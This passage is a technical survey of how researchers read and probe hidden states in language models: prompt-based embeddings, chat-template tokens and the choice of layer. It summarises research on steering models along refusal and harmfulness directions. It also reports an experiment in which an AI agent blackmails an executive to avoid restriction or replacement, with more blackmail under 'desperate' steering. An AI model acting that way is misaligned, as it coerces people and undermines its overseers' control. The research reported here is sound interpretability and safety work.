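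Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues argue that a single summary token compresses long documents too much, so they divide the text into blocks and give each block its own summary token. In *KV-Embedding*, Tang and Yang feed internal states back as a prefix that every token can attend to, and report gains of up to 10% over earlier methods that need no training.

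ReverseEOL (Lin and colleagues, June 2026) leaves the model's computation unchanged. It runs the one-word prompt once on the text and once on the same words in reverse order, then averages the two vectors. Reversing "Soup arrived cold" lets "Soup" attend to "cold". At layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B, this method raised PromptEOL's score from 74.88 to 78.69, although the reversed text alone scored only 71.30. Averaging the vectors from two different prompts on the text in its normal order gained much less, and one pair scored below the better prompt alone, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having two vectors.

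Lin and colleagues also replaced the reversed text with randomly shuffled words. The average was then 76.74, which is about half of the full gain from reversal. They take the difference as evidence that the reversed order matters and that just any change of order is not enough. However, shuffling is not a neutral control, because on average it moves half of the words that followed "Soup" in front of it, which also fixes part of the masking problem. For two other prompts, shuffling produced 40% and 32% of the gain from reversal.

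### Prompts that bring out one aspect

PromptEOL prompts the model for one word without specifying which aspect of the text it should describe. In *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2024) specify the aspect by starting each prompt with a description of a task, such as assigning the text to a category or judging its sentiment. The text comes next, followed by the one-word instruction.

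For a film review that calls the film "a small gem", the words that Mistral-7B ranked most likely to come next depended on the prompt. With PromptEOL, these were mostly words such as "one", "a" and "the". The classification prompt produced "Culture" and "Health", and the sentiment prompt produced "positive" and "good". A prompt about paraphrasing produced synonyms for words in the review, such as "intelligent" and "clever", while one about extracting facts mostly produced words from the review itself, including "gem" and "thirteen".

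Lei and colleagues' method, MetaEOL, averages the vectors from eight prompts, two for each of these four tasks. On LLaMA2-7B it scored 75.96 in the last layer, compared with 70.03 for PromptEOL. Averaging PromptEOL with seven paraphrases lowered the score to 62.72, perhaps only because the paraphrases were worse prompts.

A narrower prompt can also miss part of a sentence's meaning. The sentiment prompts alone scored 67.06, less than PromptEOL. The human ratings are based on the whole meaning of a sentence, and a vector that mostly reflects sentiment presumably places a complaint about cold soup too close to one about slow service. For the same reason, "Overall, the meal was" is a sensible ending for a probe that predicts the reviewer's verdict, but probably a poor one for a probe that identifies the dish they ordered.

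### Averaging over generated tokens

All the methods so far read hidden states from the prompt. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) read them from text the model generates. They gave 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. The model wrote 128 tokens for each caption in thinking mode, so the text was largely the start of its reasoning. They then averaged the final-layer hidden states of these tokens.

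Wang and colleagues compared the language model's vectors, computed from the captions alone, with vectors that the vision model DINOv2 computed from the images. They measured the agreement between the two sets using CKA, in a version that corrects the measure's upward bias.

The alignment was 0.410 for the average over generated tokens and 0.184 for the average over prompt tokens. No single generated token scored above 0.291, while among prompt tokens the average only matched the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. The choice of pooling matters a great deal for generated text. In a search for the captions of similar images, the average over generated tokens did best and the last generated token did worst, behind the last token of the caption. Generation usually stops in the middle of the model's reasoning, so the last token may be almost any word.

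Both headline figures come from the final layer, which favours the generated tokens. Wang and colleagues found that generated tokens aligned best in late layers and prompt tokens in intermediate ones, so the gap would probably be smaller if each kind were read at its best layer. The prompts also ended with the caption and didn't ask for a one-word answer, so the experiment doesn't show that generated tokens outperform the last token of a prompt designed to gather meaning there.

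To check whether averaging might raise the score for reasons unrelated to the captions, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times. The original average aligned better than the noisy versions when each caption was paired with its own image, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pairs. The correction for bias was important because both the noise and the shuffling raised the score under ordinary CKA.

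These controls show that averaging doesn't help unless the vectors contain something relevant to the images. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that different tokens hold complementary information. A simpler model would give the same results. Suppose that the hidden state at generated token t is

h(t) = m + e(t)

where m represents the caption's content and is the same at every token, and e(t) is independent noise. The average over T tokens keeps m and divides the variance of the noise by T. It would align better than any single token when the pairs match, and it would have no advantage when they don't.

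Another of their experiments gives better evidence that vectors can hold complementary information. They had the model generate text from captions of three different regions of the same image, and a mixture of the three resulting vectors aligned better with the image than any one of them. But this shows only that vectors from different captions complement each other, which is less surprising than if the tokens of a single reply did.

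Generated text can also add information that was not in the prompt. Given a caption about the closed Poolbeg generating station, Qwen3 correctly placed it in Dublin, while another model, OLMo3-7B, placed it in Ontario. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMo3's texts through Qwen3, the alignment rose over the first tokens and then declined, perhaps because the later tokens contained such mistakes. A researcher who reads generated tokens is therefore studying the model's reply as well as its representation of the prompt.

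### Does a closing phrase reveal a representation or create one?

Suppose a probe recovers the verdict on the meal from the hidden state at "was". The model may have worked out the verdict while it processed the review, and the phrase "Overall, the meal was" only made it easier to read. Or the model may have worked it out only because the phrase prompted it to. In the second case, the result is weak evidence of what the model represents when it receives the review alone.

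The best evidence that prompts reveal existing information comes from experiments that keep the text and change the question. Cheng and Kriegeskorte, whose experiment with a fixed vector came up earlier, also fitted more flexible maps between the hidden states under two instructions. One of these was an affine map:

h_B ≈ h_A · M + b

Here h_A and h_B are the hidden states for the same story under instruction A, such as naming its topic, and instruction B, such as naming its emotion. The matrix M and the vector b are the same for all stories. On new texts, the mapped states came close to reproducing the groupings under instruction B, and a non-linear map improved the result only slightly. If a linear map can recover a story's emotion from the state the model formed when asked about its topic, that state already contained the emotion in a linearly readable form.

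Results from Lei and colleagues suggest the same. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using LLaMA2-7B's hidden states. Accuracy was 90.63% with PromptEOL, 91.82% with a prompt about the sentiment of film reviews, and 88.97% even with a prompt written for sorting questions by type. The choice of prompt can change the model's most likely next words almost completely, but here it had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy.

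In all these experiments, though, the model read the text as part of some task, and several of the instructions came before the text, where they could change the text's own hidden states. The experiments show that one prompt can make information readable that another prompt asks for, but not that the information would be readable without any prompt.

PromptEOL provides the best case for the other view. Its prompts ending in "means" and "means in one word" are identical through "means", so causal masking guarantees identical hidden states up to that point. The rise from 59.14 to 72.10 on OPT-6.7B must therefore come from what the model computes at the few tokens that follow. The earlier experiments with rows of dots also showed that a model can use extra positions after a question to reach answers it would otherwise miss. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's data, the difference between the states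 under two instructions grew with depth, as expected if the model kept computing the requested answer from layer to layer.

A closing phrase can even make a probe's classification contradict the review. For example, a researcher could follow "Soup arrived cold." with "A guest who disagreed would say the meal was". The hidden state at the last token would presumably make "good" a likely next word, and a probe might classify it as favourable. That classification would not show that the model had represented the meal with cold soup as good.

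For broad properties such as topic and sentiment, the results generally suggest that the phrase mostly makes existing information easier to read. There is less reason to assume this for properties that take several steps to infer. A researcher can test this by comparing three probes, because adding a phrase after the review doesn't change the review's own hidden states. One probe reads the review's tokens, another reads the end of a neutral phrase such as "That was the review", and the third reads the end of "Overall, the meal was".

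If the first probe does as well as the third, the verdict was available before the phrase. If only the third succeeds, it is safer to conclude that the model can work out the verdict when prompted. The first probe might fail even if the verdict was present, because the verdict could be spread over several tokens or stored non-linearly. With chat models, researchers can also probe the template's own markers, which avoids the need to choose a phrase, but these markers also lead the model to prepare a reply.

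## The chat-template tokens after the user's message

A chat template adds the same tokens after every user message, so if their hidden states differ between two restaurant reviews, the difference must have come from the reviews through attention. It could reflect the review's content, such as the reviewer's dislike of the meal, or the reply the model is about to generate, such as an apology in the first sentence.

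The content of the user's message and the model's upcoming reply are hard to tell apart with a probe because they usually go together. Complaints tend to get apologies and dangerous requests tend to get refusals, so a probe trained on ordinary cases can score well by detecting either one. Separating them takes cases where the content doesn't get its usual reply, or readings at more than one position.

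### Harmful requests and refused requests

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt in chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. In Llama 2's template, the last token of the prompt belongs to the marker that closes the instruction. At both positions, the model can use every word of the request.

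Earlier researchers had seen the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. But a well-behaved model refuses the harmful ones and complies with the harmless ones, so the clusters could reflect either property. Zhao and colleagues therefore also collected requests on which the models misbehaved:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Defines the first cluster | Test case |
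| Harmless request | Test case | Defines the second cluster |

A harmful request that the model accepts should fall near the cluster of refused harmful requests if the hidden states reflect harmfulness, and near the cluster of accepted harmless requests if they reflect the coming reply. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests tended to lie closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, both kinds of request tended to lie closer to the cluster that received the same response, whether acceptance or refusal. Of the positions they examined, only the last token of the instruction had hidden states that grouped requests by harmfulness.

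The test shows only which property has the larger effect at each position. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state equals a for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and that another equals b if the model is going to refuse and 0 if it isn't. The clusters of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests are then centred at (a, b) and (0, 0). An accepted harmful request sits at (a, 0), which is b away from the harmful centre and a away from the harmless one, so it falls nearer the harmful cluster whenever a is larger than b. Even if refusal has the larger effect at the last prompt token, a probe for harmfulness could still work there, as long as a is not zero.

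The refused harmless requests are probably the more informative test. A model usually refuses a harmless request because something in it sounds dangerous, such as the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. If the hidden state at the end of the instruction reflected only alarming words, the hidden states for these requests should have been grouped with those for harmful requests, but most weren't.

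### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction from each of the two contrasts. The harmfulness direction runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction runs from accepted requests to refused ones. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, so the directions are nearly perpendicular. Yet adding either one to the hidden states during a harmless request made the models refuse. Steering on ordinary requests therefore can't show that the directions do different things.

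For this they designed the reply-inversion task. The prompt states what a user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally a harmful request leads to words of refusal. Here it should lead to a word of agreement, while a harmless request should lead to "No". The slides for the work give one example of each:

| What the user wants | Without steering | Steered with the harmfulness direction | Steered with the refusal direction |
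|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the answers as if the request itself had become more or less harmful. The refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't alter the model's judgement of harm. This is weak evidence on its own, because a direction with no effect would also have left the answer at "No". The bomb example is stronger evidence, because there the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", so the model in effect denies that a bomb could cause harm. A direction that made requests seem more harmful would have strengthened "Certainly".

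When a reader of the authors' online summary asked what "refusal" meant in this experiment, the authors confirmed that the refusal rate they plotted for the inversion task was the rate of "No" answers. The reader objected that a real refusal means declining to answer, and "No" is an answer. By that standard, steering with the refusal direction did not produce a refusal, which casts doubt on the claim that the direction controls refusing.

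The authors replied that the name describes what the direction does in practice. They count refusals by looking for typical refusal words, and they suspect that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by using those words. The direction makes such words more likely, and which ones appear depends on the context. They agreed that it is an open question whether models have a higher-level concept of declining to answer. They expected that if the prompt did not ask for "Certainly" or "No", the steered model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes reply with something like "No".

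This answer makes the finding about the last prompt token less surprising. The hidden state there determines the first token of the reply, so by the final layer it must differ between replies that start with "Sorry" and replies that start with "Sure". The refusal direction may reflect little more than the opening words of the reply.

### Directions for 171 emotions

The tone of a reply can vary in many ways, while refusal is yes or no. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied tone in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told it never to use the word or a direct synonym.

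The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's hidden states from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction v(e) for an emotion e in a given layer is again a mean difference, the average for the stories about e minus the average for all emotions.

These directions sometimes responded to features of a text that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant with no emotional content at all. They computed the principal components of the hidden states for these dialogues, which are the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most, and kept enough of them to account for half of the variance. Since the dialogues are neutral, variation along these components presumably reflects topic, format and the like. The researchers removed it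 from every emotion direction:

v′(e) = v(e) − Σ (v(e) · p) p, summed over the neutral components p

Each p has length 1. The step made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the main findings also held without it. Most of the readings below are projections onto v′(e), or cosine similarities with it, taken about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

The ban on naming the emotion doesn't keep related vocabulary out of the stories. A story about despair will mention debts, pleading and shaking hands whether or not it contains "desperate". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well vocabulary alone can distinguish emotions, using static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. He averaged them over stories that another replication had generated from the same prompt for 12 emotions. Directions built from these averages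 separated each emotion from the other 11 with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the word vectors. Directions built only from the vectors of the emotion words themselves reached 0.75 to 0.80.

The arrangement of the directions shows something similar. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the 171 directions runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories and found a correlation of 0.72, but the model's token embeddings alone gave 0.48. The correlation with human ratings of intensity depended more on the layers above the embeddings, rising from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 two thirds of the way up the network. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected that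 simple word embeddings might show a similar structure, and they treat the arrangement as a sanity check.

### Changing a dose or adding a "not"

Better evidence comes from prompts that differ in almost nothing but their meaning, a method covered in a later section. In one test, the user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied only the number of milligrams. They read the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The emotion readings there changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't reproduce this kind of test, and he considers it, along with steering, the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

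In a second prompt, the user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" reading. In later layers, the reading is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is greatest at the colon.

The user in this prompt is delighted, so a raised "terrified" reading on the user's own words can't reflect the mood they express. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. At the colon, the same reading could reflect the danger, an upcoming alarmed reply, or both.

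Two further comparisons show a similar division between early and late layers. In the first, a user writes that they are or are not feeling some emotion. The early layers give a similar reading at the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version has fallen almost to zero. In the second, a user says a marriage has been going really well or really badly, then describes a party planned for the next day in identical words. In the early layers, the reading for "happy" differs at the word "good" or "hard" and hardly at all afterwards. In the late layers, the difference carries over into the description of the party and becomes pronounced at the colon.

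The early layers mostly represent the emotional connotation of the current word. Later layers incorporate the context, and the researchers argue that they represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. The same pattern holds for people mentioned in a message. When a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, then refers to one of them as "her", the representation of that person's emotion is weak at "her" in the early layers and stronger in the later ones.

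### From the end of the message to the colon

To separate the user's emotion from the tone of the reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. In one, a user has put their entire retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. In another, a user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. They took readings at the punctuation near the end of the message and at the colon. The two sets of readings had a correlation of only 0.11 across the eight prompts, and the reading for "loving" was considerably higher at the colon in every one.

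They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with these averages at 0.87, and readings at the punctuation ending the user's message at 0.59. The colon readings therefore account for about 76% of the variance in the averages, and the punctuation readings for about 35%.

The direction of this result is believable, but the exact figures are less reliable. Eight prompts are few, however many emotions the researchers measured on each. The three correlations are also barely consistent with one another. If they all came from the same readings, the readings on the reply would have to be almost exactly a weighted sum of the readings at the other two positions. The figure of 0.11 more likely comes from a different selection of emotions.

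The choice of position in the user's message also gives the colon an advantage. All eight messages end with the question "What do you think?", but Sofroniew and colleagues describe the user's token as a full stop, presumably the one before the question. Because of causal masking, the hidden state at that full stop can't reflect that the user is asking for an opinion, whereas the state at the colon can.

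A more general problem is that the readings for some emotions may be high whenever the assistant speaks. If "loving" is high at every colon and in every reply, and "hostile" is low in both, then a correlation that pools emotions and prompts will be high even if the readings at the colon don't predict anything specific to the reply. The researchers' comparison with the base model, the version of Claude before its training as an assistant, suggests that the readings are partly constant across prompts. At the colon, the training had raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes on neutral prompts and on emotionally difficult ones correlated at 0.90, so they depended little on what the user had written. Subtracting each emotion's average over the prompts before computing the correlations would show how much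 of the 0.87 is specific to each reply.

The changes from training were larger in the later layers. This is consistent with those layers preparing the reply at the colon, since the training altered how the model replies more than what users say.

### The user's emotion along another direction

Another of the study's experiments suggests that the low correlation between the two positions has an explanation other than the model dropping the user's emotion once the message ends. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, with an emotion assigned at random to each speaker. They then extracted separate directions for the speaker whose turn it was and for the other speaker.

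The direction for a given emotion in the current speaker was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the same emotion in the other speaker. The directions from the stories resembled those for the current speaker.

So when the assistant's turn begins, a reading taken with the story directions mostly reflects the assistant's tone. The user's emotion may still be linearly readable along a direction that this reading does not measure. Steering with some of the other-speaker directions made the assistant react to the emotion instead of expressing it. For example, it offered reassurance when steered with the direction for a frightened other speaker. As with harmfulness and refusal, a change in the reading between two positions does not mean the earlier information is gone.

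*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of a message the closing markers carry. The image generator Qwen-Image gets its text input from the last layer of a language model that has read the request in a chat template. That input includes the hidden states of five closing markers. When the researchers swapped these states between requests, the image still showed what the original words described. They also averaged the states over 100 requests and used the average in place of the markers' own states in 40 new requests. The images stayed almost the same, with a median similarity of 0.99, although a few changed noticeably.

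However, the markers' states differed between requests. Replacing them with the average changed them by 36% of their length, so they held something specific to the request that a probe might have found. The image generator also had little need for the markers, because it had the hidden states of the request's own words. And in the last layer, a marker's state mainly serves to predict the next token, and replies to different image requests probably begin in much the same way.

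### Steering what the model says it prefers

If the model uses these emotion representations, changing them should change its replies. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 64 activities, from proofreading text to helping someone defraud elderly people. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of activities, they asked the model which it would prefer and counted the option it gave the higher probability as its choice. They then used these choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as is done to rate chess players.

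Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that named it. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding these directions in the middle layers at the tokens of half the activities. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

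The steering was strong, though, with an added vector half as long as a typical hidden state. When the researchers steered the model towards "blissful" and asked it to describe defrauding the elderly, it called this delightful at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preferences may therefore have occurred because the model no longer correctly identified the activity.

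The experiment also found that the correlation with preferences was about the same whichever layer the researchers read, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The correlations alone would have given no reason to prefer those layers.

In another experiment, the model played an AI agent at a fictional company. The agent learns that it faces restrictions or replacement and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Across six versions of the prompt, with 50 runs each, the reading for "desperate" at the colon tended to be higher for versions that more often led the agent to blackmail the executive. The hidden state at the colon is the same in every run of a given prompt, so it can help to predict how often blackmail occurs but not which runs will contain it. On one version, the agent blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when steered towards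 "desperate" and none when steered towards "calm". The vectors added for steering were only a twentieth as long as a typical hidden state. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test.

### A probe its makers did not trust

All these readings track an emotion relevant to the current text. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting representation of how a speaker feels, one that is present at every token even when the speaker is talking about something else. They generated dialogues that each begin with a description of a character's emotional state. The character shows the emotion in some dialogues, and in others hides it, talks about a neutral topic, writes a story or discusses other people. They trained a single linear classifier on the hidden states from that character's turns to pick the right emotion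 out of 15.

| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Guessing would give about 7%. The result may not show that the model keeps track of hidden feelings, even though it would count as a success by the standards of most probing studies.

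The researchers instead ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents and examined the highest-scoring passages, which contained little recognisable emotion. The scores were also very low overall. They concluded that the probe may have learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, and did not treat it as evidence of a lasting emotional state. They suggest that if such a state exists, the model may store it non-linearly, or retrieve it through attention when it becomes relevant.

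The held-out dialogues could not have revealed the problem, because they were generated with the same prompts as the training dialogues. Any pattern typical of the model that wrote them, such as a stock phrase for people who conceal anger, would appear in both sets. The opening description could also explain the high scores. If the probed model had it in context while processing the dialogue, attention could have carried the named emotion forward into later tokens.

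In a related attempt, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions representing emotions that a speaker feels but doesn't show. They averaged hidden states over dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. The resulting direction for anger instead responded to passages in which someone who might well be angry says "I am not angry". Steering with such directions made characters deny the emotion, so the researchers named them "emotion deflection" directions, after their effect rather than the label in the data.

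### Which token is the last one?

Many papers report that they read "the last token" of a chat prompt, but the findings above suggest that this phrase is too vague. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a common procedure. It takes "last-token activations" from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, formatted as chat inputs, and calls the difference between their means the refusal direction. If "last token" means the end of the template, the results of Zhao and colleagues support that name. If it means the end of the request, "harmfulness direction" would be more accurate. The data can't show which name is correct, because the harmful requests are mostly the same ones that a chat model refuses.

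Similar symbols can refer to different tokens. Zhao and colleagues use t_post-inst for the last token of the entire prompt, while *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses t_post for the marker that ends the user's turn. In Qwen's template, four more tokens follow that marker.

The last token can vary even within one set of experiments. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists prompts for arithmetic benchmarks that end with an opening reasoning tag and prompts for programming benchmarks that end with the bare template. A probe that distinguished the two kinds of task at the last token of such prompts might only be detecting the tag.

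A probe at the end of the template may miss the requests that matter most to a monitor for harmful requests, namely the harmful ones that the model is about to fulfil. The end of the template is the natural place to probe when the goal is to forecast the reply, including whether its answer will be correct, which a later section covers.

Researchers can adapt reply inversion to test whether a probe detects the reviewer's verdict or the model's coming answer. With the restaurant reviews, half of the prompts could ask the model to answer "Yes" if the reviewer liked the meal, and the other half to answer "Yes" if the reviewer disliked it. A probe trained on the first half to identify favourable reviews should have an AUROC above 0.5 on the second half if it detects the verdict, and below 0.5 if it detects the coming answer.

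Reading at the end of the message avoids most of the influence of the reply, but the hidden state there depends heavily on the final token, which can differ between messages, whereas template markers are the same in every prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained how prompts scored on a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If harmful requests in a data set tend to end in a noun and harmless ones in a question mark, a probe can separate them without any information about harm. The simplest remedy is to end every message with the same token, as "Overall, the meal was" does for the reviews.

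## Which layers carry semantic information

Researchers who probe the end of a prompt often pick a layer near the middle of the network because they expect the middle layers to carry the richest semantic information. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises an older view, from 2019 work on BERT, in which the lower layers capture words and other surface features, the middle layers capture syntax, and the upper layers capture meaning. On that view, a researcher who wants to know whether a restaurant reviewer liked the meal should instead probe a layer near the top.

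The same paper cites a 2020 finding that did not fit this picture well, in which intermediate layers gave better access to factual knowledge than the last layer. BERT's training may explain this, because its top layers have to predict specific masked tokens. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) describes the result as two stages, in which the information that identifies each input token fades towards the middle of the network, then returns near the top. A decoder-only model has to predict the next token, so its last layer may also lose some general information about the text.

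### Scoring every layer on 32 tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about middle layers on a range of models, including the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, BERT, and Mamba, a state-space model that processes text without attention. They scored vectors from every layer on 32 English tasks from MTEB: ten in classification, nine in sentence similarity, six in clustering, four in reranking and three in classifying pairs of texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16% in absolute terms, and the best layer was often around mid-depth.

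When their measures need one vector per prompt, Skean and colleagues average the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens. The benchmark scores are probably based on averages too, so a researcher who reads only the last prompt token can't assume that the same layers are best for that token.

The group's earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), gives average scores for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks where the last layer is not best |
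|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

The last column provides very little evidence. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so if all of them were equally good and the best score were due to chance, a layer other than the last would score best about 96% of the time. The difference between the average scores is better evidence, although it is also somewhat biased towards the middle layers, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they report.

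Choosing the layer without looking at the task scores avoids this problem. DiME, one of the study's measures, takes two copies of each prompt with different typing errors and checks whether their vectors resemble each other more than those of randomly paired prompts. According to *Layer by Layer*, choosing the layer by DiME improved Pythia 410M's average score by 3%. So the advantage of an earlier layer seems to be real in this model, but it is much smaller than 16%.

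### Prompt entropy

To explain the advantage, Skean and colleagues measure how spread out a prompt's hidden states are in each layer. Let Z be a table with one row per token, holding the hidden states from one layer, and let K = ZZᵀ be the table of dot products between tokens. The eigenvalues of K, written λ(i), give the total squared length of the hidden states along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives shares p(i) that add up to one. Prompt entropy is then:

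S = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ p(i)^α

The researchers normally let α approach 1, which turns the formula into the ordinary Shannon entropy, S = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

Take the four tokens of "Soup arrived cold." and suppose that their hidden states all have the same length. The entropy then depends on the angles between them:

| Cosine between every pair of tokens | Shares | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|
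| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the directions in use. The count is 4 in the top row, about 2.6 in the middle and 1 in the bottom.

In Pythia, prompt entropy falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the end. The dip deepens during training and is deeper in larger models. Skean and colleagues interpret it as compression. In their view, the early layers still carry a lot of irrelevant detail, the middle layers have discarded noise while keeping what matters, and the last layer has become too specialised in predicting the next token. In their conference talk, they advise users of decoder-only models to take the layer with the lowest entropy, which they say improves performance by 5% to 10% without any labels.

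Their own results don't fit the part about compression well, because a model can have either the dip in entropy or the advantage in its middle layers without the other. BERT's entropy stays high at all depths, yet its middle layers outperform its last. AIMv2, a model trained to predict images and text, has the dip, but its middle layers are no better than its last.

Entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose the four tokens above are perpendicular, but the hidden state of the first is ten times as long as the others. The entropy drops from 1.39 to 0.16, although the directions have not changed. In decoder-only models, the first token often has an unusually long hidden state in the middle layers, so part of the dip may come from that token.

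The claim about the last layer has better support. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed an image model before and after fine-tuning it on the task they were testing. Before fine-tuning, when the task's images differed a lot from the original training images, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. After fine-tuning, it rose through to the last layer. The last layers seem to serve whatever task the model was trained on, and language models usually aren't trained to classify restaurant reviews.

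### Two tests on newer models

Pythia 410M is a small model from 2023. Two studies from 2026 tested newer ones, and they disagree about the middle.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sets of three sentences to test whether hidden states reflect meaning or shared words. In the style of the restaurant reviews, a set might be:

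- "The soup came before the bread."
- "They served the bread after the soup."
- "The bread came before the soup."

The first two sentences mean the same thing, while the third reuses the words of the first but means the opposite. A layer passes if the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, scores for averaged hidden states often dipped at mid-depth and recovered in the upper layers, while scores for the last token mostly stagnated over the same range. A similar dip appeared on MTEB in classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, but not in clustering or reranking. The best scores were typically in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

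The dip in performance, at 40% to 60% of depth, occurs where prompt entropy is lowest and starts to rise. Skean and colleagues would expect the best representations there. Rizwan and colleagues also saw a dip in a model whose attention has no causal mask, even though its entropy hardly changed with depth. This is another reason to doubt that entropy explains which layers have good representations.

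Odonnat and colleagues found a result closer to the original claim. They trained linear probes on 24 multilingual classification tasks, using nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They too averaged over tokens, and the best layers were between 50% and 70% of depth. But moving from the last layer to 60% of depth raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.1 to +1.3 points.

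Odonnat and colleagues gained more by probing a different vector within the layer, the rescaled one that enters the feed-forward step. At 60% of depth, it beat the last layer's hidden state in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Rescaling makes the tokens' vectors similar in length before the researchers average them, and it can shrink very large coordinates. This probably makes the label easier for a probe to learn, although rescaling adds no information about the text.

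The same consideration may explain part of the disagreement. Odonnat and colleagues left special tokens out of their averages, while the formula in Rizwan and colleagues' paper averages over every token of the input. If the input includes a start token whose hidden state has a very large norm, that token would dominate the average in the middle layers. It could not dominate readings at the last token, which stagnated instead of dipping. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by repeating the tests without the start token.

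### Words, concepts and the choice of prompt

The best layers for the meaning of single words can be much lower. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of Llama 2 by Liu and colleagues, which tested whether hidden states distinguish different meanings of the same word, such as the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. This worked best around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In encoder models such as BERT, later layers are typically better.

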